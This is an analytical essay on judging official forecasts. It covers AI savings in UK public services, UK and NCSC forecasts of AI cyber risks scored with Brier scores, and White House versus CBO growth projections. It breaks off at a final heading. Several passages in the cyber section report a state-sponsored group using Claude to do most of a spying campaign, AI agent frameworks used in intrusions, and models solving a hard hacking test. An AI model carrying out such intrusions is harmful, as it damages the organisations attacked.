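Ministers' claims about public services usually describe what is possible, with no date by which anyone could check them. In January 2025 the British government said that fully digitising public services could bring savings and productivity gains worth £45 billion a year. Ministers repeated the figure when arguing for more AI in government, though it covers much more than AI.

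Two British trials from late 2024 show how hard it is to turn a useful tool into a saving. In one, the government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade separately evaluated the same product in the same months, and watched some staff do set tasks. People using Copilot wrote some documents faster than those without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no firm evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive.

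Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day. In an invented department that spends £600 million a year on office staff, the gain would be worth about £36 million if everyone used the assistant and put every saved minute to good use. It would be worth about £7 million if 40% of staff used it and did something useful with half the time they saved. The department would save money only if it also employed fewer people.

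Today's assistants are much better than those of 2024, so a department could probably achieve more now than either trial showed. But it would still have to cut jobs or produce more with the same staff, which is the part of the claim that ministers control.

These claims can still enter an official forecast, because the OBR has to count any spending cuts that ministers base on them. If the savings don't arrive, the department making the cuts will need more money or provide a worse service. A reader should look for planned savings that depend on AI, and ask what the department would do without them.

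The sums become large over several decades. In the OBR's baseline, British health spending rises from 8% of GDP in 2030–31 to 13% in 2075–76, partly because productivity grows more slowly in health care than elsewhere. In another scenario, those cost pressures disappear, perhaps because technology makes hospitals more productive, and spending reaches only about 9%. The difference, about 4% of GDP, is more than Britain's planned defence budget. The OBR does not claim that AI will deliver this saving.

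## How to score official forecasts of AI capabilities and risks

Most official forecasts of AI's economic effects run to 2030 or beyond, so nobody can score them yet. But the dates for a few official forecasts of AI's risks have already passed. About half of the British ones were too vague to score, and the rest have mostly been right. Later British forecasts, which run to 2027 and 2028, may understate the risks, because attackers have adopted AI faster than officials expected.

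The UK government released the earliest forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, in October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international AI Safety Summit. The forecast draws partly on intelligence assessments. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covers the following two years.

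### From words to probabilities

British intelligence assessors use a fixed scale, and both documents follow it.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Some of these terms stand for higher probabilities than they seem to. A "realistic possibility" is close to an even chance, and about three in ten "unlikely" events should happen. If none of the dangers an agency called "unlikely" occurred over a long record, the agency would be overstating their probability. The scale also has gaps, so an assessor who puts the chance at 22% has to round it.

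Many claims use words that aren't on the scale. The government wrote in 2023 that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. No outcome would prove that wrong, because it only claims that something is possible.

Scorers also have to interpret dates. "To 2025" might mean the beginning or the end of that year. The October 2023 paper also refers to the next 18 months, which would end in April 2025. The NCSC's two-year forecast period ended in January 2026.

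An evaluator should also check that nobody has changed the text since publication. The government's web page was last updated on 28 April 2025, suspiciously close to the deadline, but according to the page's update log (UK government, 2023), that update added another annex.

### Marking the forecasts to 2025

The table lists the main claims that have a date or a probability.

| Forecast | Claim | Stated probability | Result |
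|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Developers release larger, better language models | 95–100% | Happened |
| October 2023 | The race to build the best models intensifies | 95–100% | Happened |
| October 2023 | AI progress slows | 25–35% | Did not happen |
| October 2023 | Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones | 10–20% | Did not happen |
| October 2023 | AI fully automates computer hacking | 25–35% | Did not happen |
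| October 2023 | Terrorists still need physical supplies that AI can't provide | 95–100% | Cannot judge |
| October 2023 | Criminals' use of AI makes scams, fraud and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated | 80–90% | Cannot judge |
| October 2023 | Threats emerge that nobody anticipated | 95–100% | Cannot judge |
| October 2023 | AI speeds up fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology | 40–50% | Cannot judge |
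| October 2023 | Risks to politics and society become as significant as digital risks | None | Cannot judge |
| October 2023 | Synthetic media make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 | None | Cannot judge |
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyber attacks | 95–100% | Probably happened |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | 25–35% | No public sign of it |
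| January 2024 | Improved AI tools reach criminals and states | 95–100% | Happened, but no firm deadline |
| January 2024 | AI adds to the ransomware threat | 55–75% | Cannot judge |
| January 2024 | Only attackers with expertise, data and money make sophisticated use of AI | 80–90% | Cannot judge |

The claim about automated hacking came close to being true. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. People still made a few of the main decisions, so the hacking wasn't fully automated. A forecast of about 30% looks sensible.

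The evidence that AI increased cyber attacks is weaker than it looks. In its annual review, the NCSC (2024) reported that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, which is almost the same wording as its January forecast. An NCSC press release repeats the statement and then immediately cites the forecast. An evaluator shouldn't treat a repeated prediction as evidence that it came true.

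The NCSC's counts of "nationally significant" incidents are better evidence. They rose from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 in the following year. But the counts include attacks made without AI, so the increase supports only a score of "probably happened".

The claim about ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, can't be scored for the same reason. Nobody knows how many attacks would have occurred without AI. The NCSC also estimated how much AI would help different attackers with each step of an attack. For example, it expected novices to get much better at phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people, but no better at moving through a network once inside. These estimates are specific enough to test, but the public measurements needed to test them don't exist.

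The NCSC also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative" AI, meaning AI that transforms society. If attacks had risen sharply after such a breakthrough, that wouldn't have proved the forecast wrong.

### What the marks are worth

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The eight claims with a result score about 0.04 if we use the middle of each probability range and count "probably happened" and "no public sign" as settled. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

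The score is good, but the claims were easy to forecast. Four of the eight were almost certain to come true, and few people in 2023 doubted that companies would release better models. If the stated probabilities were right, about one of the eight claims should have turned out contrary to the forecast. None did, which would happen by chance about a quarter of the time if the claims were independent.

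An evaluator can check for alarmism by subtracting the outcome of each of the five claims about danger from its forecast probability. A positive error means the forecaster warned too much.

| Danger | Forecast | Outcome | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated hacking | 30% | 0% | +30 |
| More advanced uses before 2025 | 30% | 0% | +30 |
| Open-source models overtake commercial ones | 15% | 0% | +15 |
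| More and worse cyber attacks | 97.5% | 100% | −2.5 |
| Improved tools reach criminals and states | 97.5% | 100% | −2.5 |

The average error is +14 points, but with only five claims, chance alone would typically produce an average about 15 points from zero. The scored forecasts therefore don't show that British officials exaggerated the danger.

### Provisional marks for the forecast to 2027

In May 2025 the NCSC published a second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The period it covers hasn't ended, so these marks may change.

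| Claim | Stated probability | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the frequency and intensity of cyber threats | 95–100% | On course |
| AI tools lead to more attacks on systems without the latest security fixes | 95–100% | On course |
| More states and criminals gain access to AI hacking tools | 80–90% | Happened |
| Skilled attackers use AI automation to work at scale and evade detection | 80–90% | Scale yes, evasion doubtful |
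| Critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | 40–50% | Cannot judge |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | 0–5% | Has not happened |
| Someone develops fully automated, advanced attacks | 25–35% | In doubt |

Most of the evidence comes from the NCSC's own staff. Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining cheap AI models with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Security professionals originally used such software to test their own defences.

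Artex is the best known of these frameworks. Someone reportedly used it to break into the European Commission's systems in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, as the NCSC had predicted. But their tools were easy to detect, which counts against the prediction about evasion, though the most skilled attackers may be using tools that are harder to detect.

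The reports give no numbers, so the size of the rise is unclear. Only three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI on known weaknesses.

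The latest annual figures don't settle the matter, because they stop just before the reported rise. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*), down from 204 the year before. Private security companies were also tracking the increase (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*), which gives the reported rise some outside support.

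The prediction about full automation is the most likely to fail. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute hadn't planted a flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC titled its article *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

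Whether this makes the forecast wrong depends on what "development" of an automated attack means. If it means that a system capable of one exists, the forecast has probably failed, but if it means that an attacker has used such a system against a real organisation, a laboratory test doesn't show that the forecast failed. The NCSC also wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". It gave no probability for this claim, but the wording is less open to interpretation.

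An event given a 30% chance can happen without the forecast having been a bad one. But the forecast's error would be −70 points, and adding it to the five claims in the table of dangers would cut their average from +14 to zero. With so few forecasts, a single result can change the judgement.

Other evidence suggests that officials have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2024 the NCSC expected that attackers would need good training data of their own for sophisticated attacks until 2025. It saw only a realistic possibility that such data would matter less over time. By autumn 2026 attackers were using cheap models that anyone could download.

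In June 2026 the NCSC judged that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Something close to that was happening within about five months. The same June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months, not years.

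The NCSC has since published another assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with projections to 2028. Anyone scoring the May 2025 forecast should still use the original text.

### What the International AI Safety Reports predict

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on advanced AI for governments. When the UK government (2024) published the interim edition, it described an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations.

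The full reports mostly decline to predict how fast AI will advance. The January 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, even in the coming months and years. The 2026 edition said that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically. Those scenarios cover practically every possibility, so nobody will be able to mark the forecast wrong.

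They are more specific about what would follow if trends continued. The 2025 edition projected that by the end of 2026 some models would use about 100 times as much computing power in training as the largest models of 2023. The 2026 edition projected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take people several days. Progress during 2026 was faster than the second projection implied.

These projections are scenarios, because the writers never said the trends would continue. Companies also rarely publish how much computing power they use, so even a clear projection can be hard to check.

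This caution has a good reason, since a report that 30 countries must accept can describe disagreement among experts much more easily than it can choose between their views. But a health ministry deciding how much to spend on protection against AI-designed pathogens gets little help from three possible futures without probabilities. The report could have included the number of experts who expected each future, which would have shown the disagreement and still given later readers a forecast to score.

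### Forecasters outside government

Independent forecasters have taken more risks with their AI forecasts, and some have been badly wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 the institute compared their shorter-term predictions with what had happened.

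One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Expected year of gold | 2035 | 2030 |
| Brier score on this question | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Both groups of forecasters would have scored much better by giving this a 50% chance. A Google DeepMind system had missed gold by one point a year earlier, so the result was not a last-minute surprise.

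The groups' forecasts were least accurate on the olympiad, but they also underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI models. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%. The four questions are closely related, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. The participants made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

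British officials had the advantage of writing later. In October 2023 they noted that progress since 2020 had greatly outpaced expert expectations, and they thought a slowdown unlikely. They also avoided questions as exact as the one about the olympiad. A forecast that names a test, a standard and a date can be clearly proved wrong, which almost never happens to a prediction that risks will "increase". For both reasons, the outsiders' poor score doesn't show that officials understand AI better.

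### Reasons to warn too much or too little

A security agency has a reason to exaggerate threats. Most people forget a predicted attack that never comes, but ministers will ask why the agency gave no warning if it dismisses a danger and a hospital then has to cancel operations. The agency may also want money. The NCSC's November 2026 review set out plans for a £70 million centre to find weaknesses in British systems and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

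But an agency that sincerely believes a threat is growing will ask for money too. Some of what the NCSC published that month was also reassuring. It said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that defenders should keep a structural advantage if they invested properly. An agency trying to cause as much alarm as possible would probably have left that out.

Governments also have reasons to warn too little. Britain's technology ministry is responsible both for AI safety and for getting people to use AI. The October 2023 paper says that "disproportionate public anxiety" could stop people from adopting generative AI and deprive the country of some of its benefits. An official worried about this might soften a warning or leave out a danger that seemed too strange to mention.

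The marked forecasts don't clearly show that officials warn too much. The provisional ones suggest that officials warn too little, because attackers' abilities have grown faster than the NCSC expected. But the incentive to protect the AI industry probably isn't the main cause, since the tournament's forecasters had no industry to promote and underestimated AI progress by more. A better explanation for both records is that neither group expected such rapid progress.

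### Ministers, press offices and headlines

Public announcements of an assessment tend to leave out its probabilities. The NCSC judged in January 2024 that AI would "likely" contribute to the ransomware threat, meaning a probability of 55–75%. In its press release, the NCSC said the threat was "expected to rise". That isn't false, but few readers would guess that the assessors allowed up to a 45% chance that it wouldn't happen.

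Ministers can be even firmer. When Pat McFadden, then a senior cabinet minister, presented the May 2025 assessment, he said AI "is going to" increase the frequency and intensity of attacks, according to Tech Monitor. The assessors had written "almost certainly", so his wording was only slightly more certain than theirs.

The difference was larger in November 2026. The NCSC considered it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. In the headline of its press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain is "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline omits the probability and covers many more kinds of attack. News coverage can also understate a forecast. The headline of Constantin's article, for example, changed "highly likely" to "likely".

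Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, also warned in a speech that month of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. That phrase isn't on the assessors' scale, so an evaluator can't assign it a probability without guessing. If no such rise occurs, that should count against the speech, not the assessment.

A reader should find the original judgement and score that. A minister's record deserves a separate score, especially when the minister decides how to spend the money, because combining the two would make careful assessors look reckless.

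### Rare catastrophes

None of these methods can show whether an agency is right about a very rare disaster. Suppose one agency puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 1% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and ten years pass without one. The first forecast implied about a 90% chance of that outcome, and the second about 99%. Someone who initially trusted both agencies equally should now be only 52% confident that the second is right.

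Rejecting the 1% estimate at the usual 5% level would take about 300 years without an event. The test also assumes that the danger stays the same every year, which is unrealistic for a technology that changes every few months. The tenfold difference matters greatly to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention, but a decade of results provides almost no evidence about which estimate is right.

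An evaluator can score forecasts of the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe. For example, an agency could predict whether AI will help untrained people complete a difficult laboratory task in a controlled trial by a given date. A good record on such questions would show that the agency understands the technology, but not that its estimate of the risk of catastrophe is right, because that risk also depends on who wants to cause one and what stops them. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was.

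### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Suppose an agency forecasts that 60 of a country's 100 hospitals will suffer a serious cyber attack within two years unless they improve their defences. Eighty hospitals then buy protection that cuts each one's risk from 60% to 15%, and the other twenty do nothing.

| Hospitals | Number | Risk of attack | Expected attacks |
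|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 80 | 15% | 12 |
| Unprotected | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| All | 100 | 24% | 24 |

The agency forecast 60 attacks, but its warning prevented 36 of them and 24 occurred. The agency was right about the hospitals that ignored the warning, but a newspaper that compares 24 with 60 will call it alarmist.

Comparing protected and unprotected hospitals is useful but imperfect, because hospitals that ignore warnings may already have been easier to attack. That would make the forecast look better than it was. Records from before the warning can help separate this earlier weakness from the forecast's accuracy.

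Failed attacks are also worth counting. Britain and the European Union blamed Russian intelligence for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. A record that counted only blackouts would omit it.

Agencies can abuse this argument, because whenever a predicted harm doesn't happen, they can claim that their warning prevented it. To use it honestly, an agency has to show that people took precautions after the warning and that those precautions reduce the risk. It also helps if the original forecast said what the harm depended on. The NCSC did this in May 2025, when it said there was a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable if defences lagged or stayed the same. If those systems stay safe, that will count against the forecast only if British organisations failed to improve their defences quickly.

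## How to judge and adjust an AI forecast before the outcome is known

A finance ministry that has to set a budget now can't wait until 2036 to learn which AI forecast was right. It can run four checks that need no outcomes:

1. Compare the forecast with others of the same quantity from bodies with different incentives.
2. Follow it through successive editions and look for repeated moves in one direction.
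3. Work out what it requires of AI, and compare that with current data.
4. Look at the range around it and ask which outcomes are missing.

These checks often show whether a forecast leans optimistic or pessimistic, though they can't prove it wrong. The reader can then decide how far to adjust it. American economic growth is a good example because the White House and the CBO disagree about it so widely.

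### Two forecasts of American growth

In the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), officials forecast that the economy would grow by 3.0% a year from 2026 to 2036. The CBO expects 1.8%. The gap compounds:

(1.030 ÷ 1.018)^10 = 1.124

The White House expects the economy to be about 12% larger after ten years than the CBO expects. According to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, the president's budget would raise $7.8 trillion less revenue under the CBO's growth assumptions.

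The White House (2026) compared its forecast with three others when it published the budget. The long-run figures are for the last year each forecast covers.

| Forecast | Growth in 2026 | Long-run growth | Long-run unemployment | Long-run interest rate on ten-year government debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, November 2025 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| CBO, September 2025 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
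| Private forecasters, October 2025 | 1.8% | 1.9% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Federal Reserve, September 2025 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 4.2% | Not given |

The CBO, the Federal Reserve and private forecasters answer to different people and have no budget to defend, yet their forecasts nearly agree. The White House's projected GDP path is above the highest forecast in the Wall Street Journal's April survey, according to *What Drives the Administration’s Trend GDP Forecast?*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser.

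Some of the gap is legitimate, because only the White House assumes its proposals will take effect. But the administration's main tax law passed in July 2025, so both forecasts include it. The gap is also about four times the usual gap of about 0.3 points a year.

The administration's best argument is its first-term record. The White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026) points out that growth in 2017–19 beat the CBO's and the Federal Reserve's forecasts from around the start of 2017. This shows that independent forecasters can be too pessimistic, but it is a single three-year episode. By the White House's own figures, its two-year growth forecasts since 2002 were 1.0 percentage points too high on average, compared with 0.4 for the CBO's.

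### How much of the gap is AI

Nearly all of the disagreement is about productivity. The White House expects output per hour to grow by 2.9% a year. American Action Forum's *Productivity and Politics* sets this against 1.4% for the CBO, but the difference of 1.5 points is larger than the whole gap in growth, so the two figures can't measure the same thing. The White House's figure covers only private business outside farming. Statisticians assume that productivity in government and households doesn't grow, and the White House subtracts 0.5 points to allow for this. That leaves about 2.4% for the whole economy, one point above the CBO. Both bodies expect the workforce to add about 0.4 points. (The White House's rounded components add up to 2.8% rather than 3.0%, which accounts for the rest of the gap.)

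Productivity growth of 2.9% would be unusual but has precedents. The White House cites the years 1948–63, and American productivity also grew by more than 3% a year for nearly a decade after 1997. The American Action Forum objects that growth has never stayed at 3% or more for longer than 12 months. That test is too strict, because the figures vary so much that growth would often dip below 3% even if the trend were 3%.

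Officials attribute the faster productivity growth to deregulation, the tax law and AI. They have published estimates for the first two, and for energy policy, but not for AI.

| Cause | White House estimate (percentage points of growth a year) |
|---|---|
| Tax law, over ten years | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Deregulation | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Energy policy | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| AI | No figure |
| Total without AI | 0.5 to 1.2 |

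The administration's policies explain the whole 1.2-point gap at the top of these ranges and leave 0.7 points for AI at the bottom. The Council of Economic Advisers' earlier *One Big Beautiful Chart Book* (2025) projected average growth of 2.8% from a list of policies that didn't include AI, which would leave only 0.2 points of the 3.0% for AI.

The White House's growth forecast for the 2030s may depend on AI. The White House estimates that, compared with letting the 2017 tax cuts expire, the tax law makes GDP 4.6–4.9% higher after four years but only 2.4–2.7% higher after ten, so the law adds nothing to growth after the fourth year. It still expects growth of 2.9% a year in 2031–36, when the CBO (2026) expects the economy's potential to grow by 1.8% a year. Deregulation and energy policy together explain 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points of that 1.1-point gap. The remaining 0.2 to 0.8 points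 must come from AI or from something the administration hasn't named. If they all came from AI, the White House would be counting on AI for 0.3 to 0.9 points of growth a year, including the roughly 0.1 points already in the CBO's forecast.

Even that may be too low, because the estimate for deregulation looks wrong. The White House's *The Economic Benefits of Current Deregulatory Efforts* (2025) puts the cost of the previous administration's rules at $1.8 trillion. It assumes that each dollar of cost reduces GDP by a dollar, and concludes that removing the rules would add 0.29 percentage points to annual growth for 20 years. That extra growth would make the economy about 6% larger by the end, which is worth about $1.8 trillion in the final year alone, but the $1.8 trillion was the cost of the rules over their whole life. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $90 billion a year, or about 0.3%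 of GDP. Saving that amount every year raises the level of GDP once, which adds about 0.03 points to annual growth when averaged over a decade.

If deregulation adds that little, the White House forecast depends on AI adding about one percentage point to annual growth in the 2030s. That is more than AI adds in even the OBR's optimistic case for Britain. A Washington Examiner commentary also infers that AI accounts for a large part of the 3% forecast, and cites research suggesting AI could raise productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points.

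The tax estimate can also be disputed. In *Will the OBBBA Tax Cuts Grow the US Economy?*, McBride estimates that the law will raise long-run GDP by about 1.2%, roughly half the White House's ten-year figure, and finds that new tariffs cancel about half of that 1.2% gain.

Nobody outside the administration can say how much of its forecast depends on AI, because its published estimates are consistent with AI explaining anything from almost none of the gap to most of it. Officials could publish the figure, but for now readers who trust or doubt the forecast because of AI are guessing how much AI contributes to it.

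### A third view

When two official bodies disagree this much, it helps to find forecasters who work for neither. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The respondents answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, so most had about the same information as the two official bodies.

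The median forecast of annual growth was 2.5% in every group, according to the working paper of the same name, which is 0.7 percentage points above the CBO's forecast and 0.5 below the White House's. AI companies benefit when people expect large effects from AI, and academic economists mostly don't, so their agreement is some evidence that incentives didn't determine the forecasts. Both groups may still be overlooking the same things.

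The respondents also chose between scenarios for AI in 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI helps run laboratories and completes programming tasks that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms everyone at many tasks and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all industrial work. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%.

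Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. The economists argued that people would remain a bottleneck in many industries, that power stations and data centres take years to build, and that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They were also very unsure, with an 80% range for growth in 2050 of 1.0% to 7.0% in that scenario.

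A reader can use these answers to see how much the pace of AI matters. If growth is 3.5% with rapid progress and the overall forecast is 2.5%, growth without rapid progress must be about 2.3%:

0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.3 = 2.5

Progress during 2026 makes 14% look low. Someone who now gives rapid progress an even chance would get

0.50 × 3.5 + 0.50 × 2.3 = 2.9

which is close to the White House forecast. The calculation is rough, because medians don't combine as neatly as averages do, and because 3.5% is a long-run figure that the economy might not reach within ten years.

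It also assumes that the economists are right about how rapid progress would affect the economy, which is the source of most of the uncertainty. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that differences between the AI scenarios accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts. Even if the economists agreed on how capable AI will be in 2030, they would still disagree almost as much about growth.

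### Following a forecast through its editions

If a forecaster uses information well, nobody should be able to predict which way the next revision will go. Suppose an agency says that AI will add 0.2 points to growth in 2030, but its staff expect to have raised that to 0.4 by next year. They should publish 0.4 now. For an unbiased forecast of a given date,

expected value of the next edition = current edition

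Repeated revisions in one direction therefore suggest a bias. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, five in a row will go the same way about 6% of the time, and six in a row about 3% of the time. A reader needs six to reach the usual 5% significance level, which takes three years if the body publishes twice a year. This test only works if the target date stays the same, since a forecast for "five years ahead" can change just because its target date moves with each publication.

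The OBR's productivity forecasts and the IEA's solar forecasts both showed this pattern. In each case, a reader could have guessed the direction of the next revision years before the errors were fully visible.

Sometimes the cause is caution, as a committee that has changed its mind may spread the change over several editions to avoid looking erratic. Suppose an agency moves half of the remaining way to its real view each time, and publishes 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.4. The next steps will be 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to another 0.1. A reader who spots the pattern can use 0.5 as the forecast straight away.

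The published record on AI is too short for this test because it shows only one move, which was upwards. In the passage of its September 2025 update quoted in Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* (2025), the CBO named the tax law, tariffs and lower immigration, but not AI, as the main reasons for its revisions. By January 2026 the CBO (2026) was listing AI among the supports for growth in 2027 and 2028, and in February it put the effect at about 0.1 points a year.

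The OBR did not change its productivity judgement in October 2026. The IMF's range of 0.1 to 0.8 points is separate from its forecast, so the IMF could change one without changing the other. The war in the Middle East also makes revisions to the IMF's world growth forecast a poor guide to its views on AI.

A reader can still judge whether news since the last edition should have raised or lowered the forecast. AI improved quickly during 2026, and more firms used it. Both are reasons for the CBO and the OBR to raise their AI assumptions, and there is no similarly strong reason to cut them. If the next revision is more likely to be a rise than a cut, the current assumptions are already too low.

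This applies only to the AI assumption, which can change while the total stays the same, as happened in the CBO's February forecast. The CBO expects productivity to grow more slowly after 2030 than before, whereas the OBR's optimistic case has most of AI's benefit arriving after 2030. The CBO's post-2030 productivity forecast is worth watching in the next few editions.

A missing forecast can be informative too. According to the American Action Forum, the White House's review of September 2025 had the 3% average. The Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* reports that the administration expected growth of 3.2% in 2026 at that time. By November the White House had raised this to 3.5%, partly because it expected a rebound from the government shutdown. The Office of Management and Budget's *Mid-Session Review* (2026), from September, contains no economic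 forecast. But it attributes part of a rise in expected revenue to "economic changes", so officials had presumably updated some of their assumptions.

By then the 2026 forecast looked hard to reach. The *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* from CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, put first-quarter growth at an annual rate of 2.0%. To reach 3.5% by the fourth quarter, the economy would have had to grow at about 4% for the rest of the year. In August the data company S&P Global expected growth of 2.1% for 2026 as a whole, according to the University of Arizona's *S&P Global U.S. Forecast Update August 2026* (2026). Officials may have left out the forecast for an innocent reason, but they have the most reason to skip an edition when the news is bad, so the last published figure deserves less trust.

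### Working back to the inputs

When a body publishes only AI's total effect, a reader can run the usual task-based calculation backwards:

share of all tasks done with AI = total gain ÷ average cost saving

The table does this for three forecasts of AI's effect after ten years. It uses Acemoglu's saving of 14.4% and a more generous 30%.

| Forecast | Gain after ten years | Tasks needed at a 14.4% saving | Tasks needed at a 30% saving |
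|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1% | 7% | 3% |
| White House, lowest inference | 3% | 21% | 10% |
| White House, highest inference | 9% | 63% | 30% |

A reader can then compare these shares with data on use. According to *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), 37% of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. If that share never rose, each user would have to do about a fifth of their work with AI to match the CBO's figure at the lower saving, or less than a tenth at the higher one. That is a modest requirement over ten years, with better systems arriving every few months, and it is another reason to think the CBO's assumption is low.

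The lowest White House inference looks quite reachable, but the highest is far more demanding. Even at a 30% saving, firms would have to use AI for nearly a third of all work in the economy, measured by cost and counting jobs such as nursing, building and driving. Today's AI could contribute to much of that work, and its successors to more, but employers would have to reorganise within a decade.

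It is easy to test an input against the wrong data. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calculates that AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and says this seems to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's effect, which are around 1% after ten years. But those estimates are of productivity gains, not spending on data centres.

### What the range leaves out

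A range can mislead even when the central forecast is sensible. A quick check is whether the two ends are about equally far from the central figure. The OBR's long-run productivity scenarios fail this check because they go much further below the baseline than above it.

The next step is to check where other forecasters' estimates fall within the forecast's range of scenarios. The White House tested its debt projections against a low-growth scenario of 2.5% a year, but the CBO, the Federal Reserve and private forecasters all expect less than 2%. The administration's pessimistic case was therefore more optimistic than their central forecasts. Under that low-growth scenario, federal debt reaches 113% of GDP in 2034 even without the planned spending cuts and tariff revenue, which is still below the 117% that the CBO projected before the tax law passed.

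The White House also published an estimate that growth one percentage point lower in every year to 2036 would add $4.3 trillion to deficits. This figure is more useful because readers can scale it to any growth rate they find more plausible.

Some forecasts leave out entire kinds of outcome. White House economists say that AI able to do every human task would bring "absolutely explosive growth and … a very different world", but leave it outside the scope of their chapter. In their growth forecast, AI raises productivity while unemployment stays at 3.7% in every year from 2027 to 2036. By contrast, the economists in the survey forecast that if AI progresses rapidly, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030, and the richest tenth would hold 75% of the country's wealth.

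A government would rather not publish those outcomes. Fast growth from AI is possible without them, but an official who relies on a large gain from AI ought to show what happens to the budget if jobs also disappear.

Interest rates provide a similar check. The White House expects faster growth than anyone else, but lower long-term interest rates than the CBO or private forecasters. Faster growth usually pushes rates up, because firms compete to borrow for new investment. There may be a good reason to expect both this time. But the White House's forecasts for growth, unemployment and interest rates all differ from outside forecasts in the direction that makes the budget look better, which would be unlikely if the errors were independent.

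### How much of a past bias to subtract

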